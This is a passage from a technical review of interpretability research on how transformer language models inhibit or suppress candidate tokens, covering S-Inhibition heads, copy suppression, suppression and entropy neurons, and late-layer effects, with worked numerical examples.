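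3. The name movers compute their queries from the residual stream at "to". The copied information lowers their attention scores for "John".
4. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and raise its logit.

An invented example shows why the third step matters so much. Suppose a name mover compares only the three name positions ("Mary", "John" and "John") and gives each an attention score of 2. Each position then receives a third of the attention. Since "John" occupies two of them, the head copies "John" twice as strongly as "Mary". Now suppose the S-Inhibition heads subtract 3 from the scores of both "John" positions:

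attention to "Mary" = e² / (e² + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.91

If the head adds four times its attention on each name to that name's logit, "John" leads by 1.33 before the subtraction and "Mary" leads by 3.28 after it. Mary's attention score stays at 2. In this example, subtracting more than about 0.7 from John's attention score is enough to change the winner.

The S-Inhibition heads pass on a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which identifies where that name first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues altered the names or their order, then inserted the heads' output from the altered sentences into the model as it processed the original ones. The table shows the average of Mary's logit minus John's.

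| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" did originally, although the model is still reading a sentence that repeats "John". The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

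Each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the token signal counts as 0 when it comes from unrelated names. Position therefore matters more than the name. The relevant positional information is probably the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because Mary's lead did not change when the output came from sentences with longer openings but the same distance.

These signals depend on more than repetition. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines 137 names-task prompts that lead to errors and reports that information about the object in the sentence changes how the S-Inhibition heads read the repeated name. When the researchers inserted only this changed inhibition into the name movers' queries, the known circuit chose the repeated subject on 120 of the 137 prompts. They could not tell which property of the object was responsible.

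S-Inhibition heads influence the answer but are easy to miss. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that an automated method that scores the parts of a circuit individually gives these heads low scores and fails to recover all of them when it searches for a small circuit. A survey that keeps only the highest-scoring components may therefore leave out the ones that determine which name the others copy.

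### Supplying inhibition where it is missing

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same arrangement in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct name in all 1,000 of their names-task sentences. They then tested it on a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt gives one solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and asks what colour the pencil is. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

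The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy a word from the text. The tasks differ mainly in how the mover heads find the word to copy. In the colour task, the repeated word is "pencil", which helps locate the right answer. Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers attend to the second "pencil" and pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Blocking three randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

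A signal for one position can have the same effect on attention as a signal against all the others. In the earlier example, adding 3 to Mary's score would also have raised its share to 0.91, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In practice, the two signals require different information. The names task identifies the candidate to avoid, whereas the colour task identifies the one to copy.

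The three inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium (L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13) are active in the colour task but do not help the model pick the correct colour. They spread their attention over all the colours because no repetition marks the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the heads' output with output from a different prompt, the correct colour's lead grew by 1% to 3%.

The researchers then supplied the missing information by making the inhibition heads divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with L19H1, the negative head in this model's names circuit.

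| Heads directed to the wrong colours | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

No previously correct answer became wrong. The mover heads also responded as they do in the names task, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing about three times as much to the correct colour's lead. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads work similarly on both tasks.

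Merullo and colleagues used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. Their experiment shows that inhibition can determine which colour the model produces once something has identified the wrong colours, but GPT-2 Medium didn't identify them by itself. The researchers suggest that the model may work out which object the question is about too late for the inhibition heads to use that information. This is plausible because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, but the researchers did not test it.

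L19H1 may inhibit more directly. In the names task, it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name, which is the wrong answer. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 Small lower the correct name's logit instead. Path patching ranked L19H1 as the most important single head for the correct name's lead over the wrong one.

The heads that most affect L19H1's queries are L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9, which are mostly separate from the heads that direct the movers. In the colour task, L19H1 gives most of its attention to the first token of the text and usually less than 5% to the colours, so it has little effect there without the researchers' intervention.

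### A signal that points to a position

How does an S-Inhibition head in one layer affect a name mover in another when every component writes to the same residual stream? Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, returned to GPT-2 Small to find out. They split each head's output-value matrix into 64 simple pieces, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

W_OV = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

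Each piece reads how far the residual stream points along one direction, uᵢ, and writes along another, vᵢ, with strength sᵢ. To see which pieces could influence a later head, the researchers used a score from earlier work:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix that writes, W₂ is the matrix that reads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The score is high when W₁ writes in directions that W₂ is sensitive to. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to be useful, but for each S-Inhibition head, one or two of the 64 pieces stood out. In L8H6, the strongest piece's score with the name mover L9H9 was five standard deviations above the average.

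Merullo and colleagues tested whether these pieces matter when the model runs by measuring L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the subject's first mention. This difference is about 0.7 in the intact model. Deleting the strongest piece from one S-Inhibition head generally reduced it by 7% to 14%, but deleting L7H3's had little effect. When they kept only the strongest piece of every S-Inhibition head, the difference was still about 0.3. Keeping only the piece with the largest sᵢ in each head left 0.04, so the inhibition signal isn't in the directions in which these heads write most strongly.

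The researchers then replaced the whole output of a head with a multiple of the output direction of its strongest piece. The sign of the multiple determined which of two positions L9H9 avoided. For L8H10, the same multiple could favour whichever name came first, "Mary" in "Mary and John" and "John" in "John and Mary". The replacement contains no information about the names, so the signal indicates a position in the text.

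Changing attention doesn't always change the answer. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals between pairs of similar sentences, the correct name's average lead shrank by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name only 35% of the time. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose reduced the lead by 111.5% and changed 45.1% of the answers. A baseline direction increased the lead by 8% and changed none.

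The names task has only two candidates, so the researchers designed the Laundry List task, which has more. Each text names several things to buy and then repeats all but one in a different order. For example, after "I will buy a plate, a pear, a pen, and a textbook", the next sentence might mention getting the plate, the pen and the pear, and end with "and then the". The model should answer "textbook". The researchers made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

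The S-Inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as expected if they exclude items the text has mentioned twice. But GPT-2 Small tended to choose the last object in the list whether or not it was right, and its accuracy fell as the lists got longer.

With more than two objects, changing one piece could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three pieces at once, trying 21 settings for each. Nearby combinations of settings tended to direct attention to the same object, so the combinations formed a region for each position in the list. With around nine or ten objects, these regions became small and began to break up.

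Choosing a setting from the correct object's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three. On lists of eight, accuracy with this method reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on lists of four. As in the colour task, the researchers needed to know the correct answer to choose the setting. The limited number of distinct regions could explain part of the model's difficulty with long lists, but the model remained unreliable on them even with a suitable signal.

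This signal also appears in ordinary web text. The S-Inhibition heads are especially active in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items. The researchers found a similar channel in Pythia-160M.

### Answers the model has already given

Many questions have several correct answers, and a model listing them has to avoid repeating itself. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with a particular actor. They studied only lists in which all three answers were correct, which left at least 116 lists for each model in the cities task and between 206 and 1,285 in the other two.

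A model could avoid repeating answers by steering later attention heads away from earlier answers, as the S-Inhibition heads do. Or it could recall all the answers each time and then lower the logits of those it had already given, which is closer to copy suppression. Yan and Jia found the second pattern in both models. From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all three answers at every step. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of answers already in the list, and the feed-forward blocks lowered them further.

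Suppose a model supports three Chinese cities with the invented logits below and subtracts 5 from each city it has already named.

| Step | Logits before suppression (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou) | Logits after suppression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | Beijing |
| 2 | 6, 5, 4 | 1, 5, 4 | Shanghai |
| 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 1, 0, 4 | Guangzhou |

Suppression changes the answer at the second and third steps. But Shanghai comes before Guangzhou because of how strongly the model supports each city, not because of suppression.

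To locate the source of the suppression, Yan and Jia separated attention's output by the part of the text attended to. Attention to an earlier answer lowered that answer's logit in the late layers. They also compared the output of the feed-forward layers with and without attention to earlier answers. With that attention intact, these layers lowered the logits of old answers and raised those of new ones. An earlier answer is therefore suppressed as a candidate but also helps the model recall other answers. In a lateral-inhibition network, competing candidates would not help each other in this way.

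In another experiment, Yan and Jia added noise to the earlier answers and then restored the activity of individual components. Restoring the most important components raised the correct answer's probability by about 0.55. The model clearly depends on the earlier answers, but the noise disrupts both the suppression of those answers and their help with recall, so the increase doesn't measure suppression alone. Yan and Jia also used only one prompt wording for each model and dataset, and relied mainly on the logit lens to measure support.

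### A forbidden right answer

An instruction can also exclude a candidate. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one that studied the names task) asked Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements in one word. Each prompt included instructions to be truthful and to avoid one forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be "California", "Florida" or "floor". Only forbidding "California" makes the two instructions conflict, because it is the right answer.

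In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the right answer instead of a wrong one reduced the right answer's odds by a factor of about 1,100 on average. That reduction would lower a probability of 99% to about 8%. The average effect is this large partly because the researchers kept only prompts where the odds fell by a factor of at least 100.

To locate the suppression, "Forbidden Facts" divided the final residual stream of Llama-2-7B-chat into 1,057 contributions: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks. It then took a component's contribution from a prompt that forbade a wrong word and replaced it with the same component's contribution from a prompt that forbade the right answer, without recomputing later components. Replacing the 35 most effective components, 28 of which were heads, was enough to reproduce the full suppression. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter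 versions required 36 and 34 components.

The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads. Most of the ten also tended to lower the logit of whatever word they attended to. But the mechanism was less uniform than copy suppression in L10H7. One head ranked twelfth in importance but gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, and the researchers could not fully explain what directed any single head.

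The candidate's strength partly affected how much it was suppressed. The most important heads attended most to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, less when it was a related wrong answer, and least when it was unrelated. They therefore suppress "California" more than "floor" when the model is already predicting "California". L10H7 similarly suppresses a word more when the model is predicting it. Under lateral inhibition, support for "California" would instead increase the suppression of its rivals.

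The heads can also suppress a word that no instruction forbids. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the 7-billion-parameter model completed the Golden Gate Bridge sentence with the correct answer, "California", 96.3% of the time. When the prompt described the model as an assistant "from California", the probability of that answer fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

Replacing only the top suppressing head's output with its output from the original prompt restored "California" to first place, at 37.3%. Doing the same for three heads and four feed-forward blocks raised it to 94.3%. The same method worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers found no version that worked on the largest. "California" was both in the text and likely to come next, which are the two conditions for copy suppression. These heads therefore seem to combine the instruction with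 a more general tendency to suppress expected words that the text contains.

When the right answer is forbidden, the heads suppress it together with its close variants, and the model usually outputs the remaining candidate it already ranked highest. For example, if the model's leading words were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", it would tend to answer "Tennis".

### Selection or exclusion?

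An attention softmax makes positions compete, and inhibition can widen the gap between them. The toy copy-suppression head reduced a gap of d between two candidates' logits by k tanh(d/2), where k is the suppression strength. A copying head of the same strength whose attention scores also came from the candidates' logits would increase the gap by that amount, favouring the stronger candidate. With k = 2, it would increase a lead from 0.1 to 0.2, as the accumulator model did at β = 0.5.

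The name movers don't appear to work this way. In the weight calculations by McDougall and colleagues, a predicted word strongly attracted L10H7's attention but not theirs. The name movers' support for "Mary" also comes too late to increase the inhibition of "John" at that position, because the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Candidate strength could still have some influence, since earlier components might have built up some support for a name.

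The inhibition targets repeated names even when repetition doesn't indicate the answer. Wang and colleagues found that in the variation where an extra sentence mentions "Mary" again, the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". This may partly explain why Mary's lead over John was smaller in that variation.

In a much smaller model, candidates lowered each other's logits, but neither became clearly more likely than the other. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes transformers trained only on a simplified task with six names. In the version with one attention head, attending to a name raised that name's logit and slightly lowered the others. But the head attended about equally to both names in the prompt, and each name received a probability of about 0.5.

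The arithmetic explains why. Suppose attending fully to a name adds a to its own logit and subtracts b from the other's. If the head gives a share p of its attention to "Mary" and the rest to "John", the gap between their logits is

(2p − 1)(a + b)

The mutual lowering, b, widens the gap, but the gap is zero when p is one half. Inhibition can therefore help a name be produced only if attention already favours that name.

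Whether S-Inhibition counts as selection depends partly on the definition. In a broad sense, a mechanism selects if it determines which of several available candidates the model outputs. The S-Inhibition heads meet that standard, because reversing their signals reverses the answer. Merullo and colleagues similarly describe part of the names circuit as controlling "selection among competing alternatives in context". Van Geffen's model of word recognition also needed outside information about the task to choose a translation. A repetition signal or an instruction could have a similar function in a language model.

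Winner-take-all has a narrower meaning, because the candidate with the largest input must win. The S-Inhibition heads mark one candidate as ineligible. In the names task, this leaves only one of the two names, which becomes the answer. When a model lists cities or has to avoid a forbidden word, several candidates remain, and their relative support determines which one is produced. "Exclusion by rule" therefore describes these cases more accurately than winner selection, although the forbidden-word heads also respond to the probability the model assigns to the excluded word.

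L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium is the least settled case. It directly lowers the wrong name's logit and widens the correct name's lead, as selection by inhibition should. Most of the main mover heads come before it, so it could respond to the support they give the correct name. To test this, one could add support for the correct name just before layer 19, without changing the wrong name's logit, and measure whether L19H1 lowers the wrong name more. If it doesn't, L19H1 is probably also responding to the wrong name's repetition.

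## What do neurons that lower tokens do?

L10H7 can lower "love" in one text and "Adobe" in another, because what a head writes depends on the word it attends to. A neuron in a feed-forward block always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation, so its weights are enough to calculate which tokens it can lower.

### Suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differ only in their random starting weights. They found three common patterns in how neurons affect the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others roughly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers a related group, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, raising one part, such as tokens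 that begin with a space, and lowering the rest.

Two statistics distinguish these patterns automatically. If x is the effect on a token, μ the average effect and σ the standard deviation, then

skew = average of (x − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Kurtosis is high when a neuron's effects on a few tokens are far from its average effect, and the sign of the skew shows whether those effects are above or below the average. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The table shows three invented neurons, assuming a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

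| Neuron | Effects on the vocabulary | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on 500 tokens, −1 on 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become more common after about the halfway point of the network, with a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. GPT-2's tied embeddings might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and got largely the same result.

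A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a whole group of tokens at once, so it mainly affects how the group competes with other tokens and does little to decide between members of the group. For example, if years together have a probability of 0.6 and the neuron subtracts 1 from the logit of every year, their total probability falls to 0.36, but the ratio between the probabilities of "1970" and "1971" stays the same.

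Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is one they lower. They suggest that these neurons fire when a group of tokens is "plausible but not certain". Since GPT-2 Medium has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same group, they think the model may combine them. The neurons' separate errors would then partly cancel, making the estimate better calibrated.

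The firing rates fit this suggestion but don't establish it. Suppose a year is plausible at 100 of the 10,000 positions in a text, and is the next token at 50 of them. A neuron fires at 25 of those 50, at 40 of the other 50 plausible positions, and nowhere else. It then fires before half of all years but only 0.4% of other tokens. Yet among the plausible positions, it fires more often when the next token isn't a year. To find out whether real suppression neurons respond to uncertainty, researchers would have to compare positions where the model gave years the same probability just before the neuron acted.

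### Removing the current word

Some neurons lower a token that was already unlikely to come next. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis looked for token-detecting neurons in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023). A neuron qualified if at least 95% of its activations came from a group of at most five tokens, and if it activated at least 95% of the time when one of them was the current token. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers. Most detect variants of a single word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

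Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons lower the scores of the tokens they detect. For example, one that responds to "weather" lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next tokens. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the identity of the current token while it predicts the next one, a kind of clean-up that Elhage and colleagues had suspected.

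"Patterns" and "weather" have different roles here, though they may look like competitors. The residual stream at the position of "weather" starts as that word's embedding, which records the input. In a model with tied embeddings, whatever remains of this record at the end also raises the logit of "weather" as the next word. Removing it lowers that logit, even if no component had predicted that the word would repeat.

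For candidates to compete through a neuron, the neuron would also have to respond to how much support each one has. But a token detector responds only to the current word. It fires on "weather" whether the context favours "patterns", "conditions" or "forecast". The attention head L10H7, by contrast, responds to the word the model is predicting and largely ignores the current one.

Voita and colleagues inferred the neurons' role from their output weights, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much removing them would change the final prediction. These neurons are also in early layers, so later components can build on or cancel their output.

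### Do late suppression neurons sharpen or flatten?

Suppression neurons in the last layers are more likely to act on real candidates. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, using the same two statistics. Prediction neurons become common from about the middle of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model. Their density reaches about 25% in the Phi models, several times that of GPT-2 or Pythia.

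Lad and colleagues call the last stage of processing "residual sharpening". They suggest that suppression neurons delete features the model no longer needs, lower the probability of invalid tokens, or calibrate confidence. The name fits only some of these functions. They note that a suppression neuron can sharpen the distribution by lowering the probability of tokens other than the most likely one, or flatten it by lowering the probability of the most likely token.

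The same neuron could do both. Suppose it subtracts 1 from the logit of every year, and the only candidates are one year and one noun.

| Position | Logits before (year, noun) | Logits after | Leader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year leads | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.73 → 0.50 |
| The noun leads | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.73 → 0.88 |

The neuron's weights are the same in both rows, so skew and kurtosis can't show which effect is typical. That depends on the texts in which the neuron fires.

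Lad and colleagues tracked the model's confidence by using the logit lens to measure entropy after each layer. In some models, including Pythia, entropy sometimes rises in the final layers, where suppression neurons are densest. This suggests that suppression neurons flatten the distribution, but those layers also contain attention heads and other neurons. Some of these other neurons raise entropy without lowering any particular token, so the rise could occur even if the suppression neurons mostly sharpened the distribution.

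Lad and colleagues leave open whether suppression neurons flatten or sharpen the distribution over next tokens. One could test this directly by removing one such neuron's output at many positions where it fires. The neuron flattens the distribution if removal usually increases the top token's advantage, and sharpens it if removal usually reduces that advantage.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) mean-ablated individual neurons in the last layer of Llama 2 7B. Over 4,000 tokens, they measured how much the entropy changed and how often the top prediction changed. This comes close to testing what suppression neurons do, but they did not separate the neurons that lower a group of tokens from the rest, so the result doesn't settle the question.

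Lad and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Classifiers that combined several neurons were more accurate still. Suppression neurons therefore carry information about whether "ing" comes next. However, a classifier works equally well whether a neuron is more active or less active before "ing", so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which is true.

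Looped models run the same layers several times before producing a token, so late suppression could happen repeatedly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that each pass tends to go through stages like those of an ordinary model, with next-token predictions improving towards the end of the pass. The loop, which ordinary transformers lack, could in principle let candidates inhibit each other over several rounds, but the improved predictions don't show that this happens.

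### Neurons that reduce what they detect

The sign of a neuron's effect is less predictable in many newer models. GPT-2's activation function never gives a value below about −0.17, so a suppression neuron there can hardly raise the tokens it usually lowers. Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which read the residual stream x in two ways and multiply the results:

activation = Swish(g · x) × (i · x)

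The vectors g and i are the neuron's gate and input weights. Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is large and positive but i · x is negative, the activation is negative, so a neuron that would otherwise lower "again" raises it.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. An enrichment neuron adds to a direction it detects, while a depletion neuron reduces it. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights. In all 12 models, the median similarity is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last few. The shift is modest, and even in late layers, relatively few neurons meet the researchers' cut-off of −0.5 for depletion neurons.

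A depletion neuron lowers a candidate more when the candidate itself has more support. This resembles decay in the accumulator model, not lateral inhibition, which depends on the rival's strength.

Conditional depletion neurons have a structure that could produce lateral inhibition. They read the direction they reduce through i, but g detects something else. If i detects support for A and g happens to detect support for a rival B, the neuron's contribution to A is roughly

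−c × (support for A) × (support for B)

where c is a positive constant. More support for B would then lower A further, as lateral inhibition requires. Some of the 12 models have many conditional depletion neurons in their middle to late layers, so these are a sensible place to look for it. The one that Gerstner and Schütze describe works differently, however. When the model predicts words such as "today" or "nowadays" but not "these", the neuron raises "these", perhaps because "these days" would fit. Support for one candidate helps another.

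Gerstner and Schütze's main example of a depletion neuron, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, acts on "again". It often activates strongly at punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". They suggest that it may keep the model from predicting the similar word "again" by mistake, which would mean it lowers a competing token. But after "once", where "again" is plausible and already has weak support, the neuron slightly increases that support. So even a neuron with a clear negative relation between input and output can lower a candidate in one sentence and raise it in another.

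The researchers chose their examples partly because they were easy to interpret, and left ablation experiments to later work. The pattern across layers differs between architectures. In GPT-2, neurons that write against their own input are mostly in earlier layers, and the OPT token detectors are also in early layers.

### Confidence without selection

Entropy neurons change the model's confidence while having almost no direct effect on any token. Gurnee and colleagues named them after finding a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output weights were among the largest in the model, but whose effects varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing should have had small ones.

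Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by S, a number proportional to the stream's length. Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. This lengthens the stream, so S grows and every logit shrinks.

Let v be the length of the part of the stream that affects the logits, and n the length of the part that the unembedding ignores. The two parts are perpendicular, so S is proportional to √(v² + n²). Compared with a stream in which n is zero, the model divides all the logits by

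T = √(1 + n²/v²)

This is the temperature formula, except that the neurons set T. If n equals v, T is 1.41. The invented logits of 3, 2 and 1 for "love", "war" and "peace" become 2.12, 1.41 and 0.71, and the probability of "love" falls from 0.67 to 0.58.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting S change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing S did not significantly change the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, fixing S removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

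The formula also allows the reverse effect. If the ignored part of the stream already points one way, a neuron that writes the other way shortens that part and makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron in GPT-2 Medium, with an output vector nearly opposite to the first neuron's. They also saw cases where higher activation of the first neuron lowered entropy, which this kind of cancellation could explain.

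Entropy neurons are the clearest example of neurons that control a model's confidence without favouring any candidate token. Ablating them rarely changes the top prediction. They can still affect the text a model produces if the software samples from the distribution, because a flatter distribution makes the other tokens more likely to be chosen.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which adjust each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. It makes the model less confident overall and moves its predictions closer to real token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Unlike a change of temperature, this can reorder candidates, because it lowers a common token's logit relative to a rare one's regardless of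 which is higher.

### Repeated text and retrieved documents

Repetition activates both copy suppression and entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues built 100 sequences, each consisting of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small predicted the text much better and with much more confidence, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

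They then limited each neuron's activation in the second pass to its average from the first. For neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11), this reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming far more confident. Limiting the other neurons had smaller effects, and for two of them the entropy rose slightly.

Induction heads help to activate neuron 11.2378. Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling L5H1 alone greatly reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but disabling all three heads brought the activation close to its level in the first pass. The heads therefore raise the copied token's logit and also help to activate a neuron that reduces the resulting confidence.

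In ordinary web text, neuron 11.2378 slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss when it didn't. Wang and colleagues had suggested this kind of hedging as a role for the negative name mover heads.

L10H7 also makes the model less confident when text repeats, but it does so by lowering the copied token's logit. Suppose the copied token has a logit of 6 and two rivals have logits of 2 and 1.

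| Change | Logits (copied token, first rival, second rival) | Copied token's lead | Gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lower the copied token by 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Divide all logits by 2 | 3, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both changes halve the copied token's lead, but only the second changes the gap between the other tokens. So measuring the gap between two tokens that are not in the text can help distinguish copy suppression from a general drop in confidence.

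Something similar happens when a model answers from documents retrieved and added to its prompt. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) selected correct answers from a question-answering dataset during which the induction heads were especially active. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads raised loss and entropy more than ablating random heads did. In this setting, induction heads help find the answer and make the model more confident.

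In the three models tested, ablating the induction heads tended to reduce the activity of the entropy neurons, while ablating random heads had little effect. Ablating the entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers. Induction heads thus appear to increase confidence by copying and to decrease it by activating entropy neurons. The first effect must be stronger, because ablating the heads raised entropy overall.

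As a result, a model can seem unsure of an answer that it has correctly taken from a document. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this makes entropy a less reliable sign that an answer is made up. High entropy may also make it look as if several candidates are close in probability, when an entropy neuron has only reduced the lead of one that was clearly the most likely.

### When late layers favour the wrong answer

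Late changes to the logits can also make a correct answer less likely. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts, and the models did only about as well as chance. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama gave each of the three answers almost equally often.

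However, the models contained information about the correct count. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at the word's last token, and for most layers it identified the count more than 80% of the time on words it had not seen. The classifier was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information does not reach that position.

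To find out what happens next, they used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. After each component, they measured

gap = p(the answer the model finally gave) − p(the correct count)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, the attention heads added about 9 points and the feed-forward block added about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late increase came from the last feed-forward block, which added about 7.5 points.

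Datta and colleagues interpret this as late suppression of the correct count. But the gap also grows if a component only raises the logit of the wrong answer, because softmax then lowers the probability of the correct answer.

The choice of prompts also matters, because the wrong answer always finishes ahead on prompts the model got wrong, so any layer that helped it win will seem to work against the truth. Qwen often answers "1", so a simpler explanation may be that the late layers favour "1" whatever the word is. This would help the model on the one-third of prompts where "1" is correct. The late layers still make the wrong candidate win on many of the other prompts, but they may not do so by detecting the correct count and suppressing it.

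Another experiment gives better evidence that a specific component pushes the model away from the correct count. Datta and colleagues paired prompts with different answers and inserted one component's output from the first prompt into the model as it processed the second. They used only pairs where the model, given the first prompt, favoured that prompt's correct count over the average of the other two. Inserting most components' outputs moved the model towards that count or had little effect. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved it away, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts.

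This head works against an answer the model favours, as the negative name mover heads do in the names task. The measure is still a difference between logits, so the head could be lowering the correct count or raising the others. Measuring its direct effect on each of the three numbers, separately for prompts the model answers correctly and incorrectly, would show which it does.

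## When does suppression form, and does it persist in larger models?

L10H7 corrects copying in the trained GPT-2 Small, but McDougall and colleagues point out that a head may form for a different reason than the main way it lowers the loss once training is complete. For example, L10H7 lowers the logit for "prison" when it attends to "prisons", but it may have acquired this behaviour only after it formed.

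### Three theories of why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative. Each comes with a test on checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

One theory is that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence, which is close to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that these heads hedge. L10H7's effects on entropy and calibration fit this theory, but they also fit the other two. The proposed test is to find the texts where a newly forming head lowers the loss most and check whether the model had assigned nearly all its probability to a wrong token there.

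Another theory is that the heads form to correct naive copying, as L10H7 does with "love" in the proverb. If so, negative heads should appear in the checkpoints at about the same time as copying heads.

The remaining theory concerns tied embeddings. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the residual stream for token t is also t's unembedding direction, so it adds

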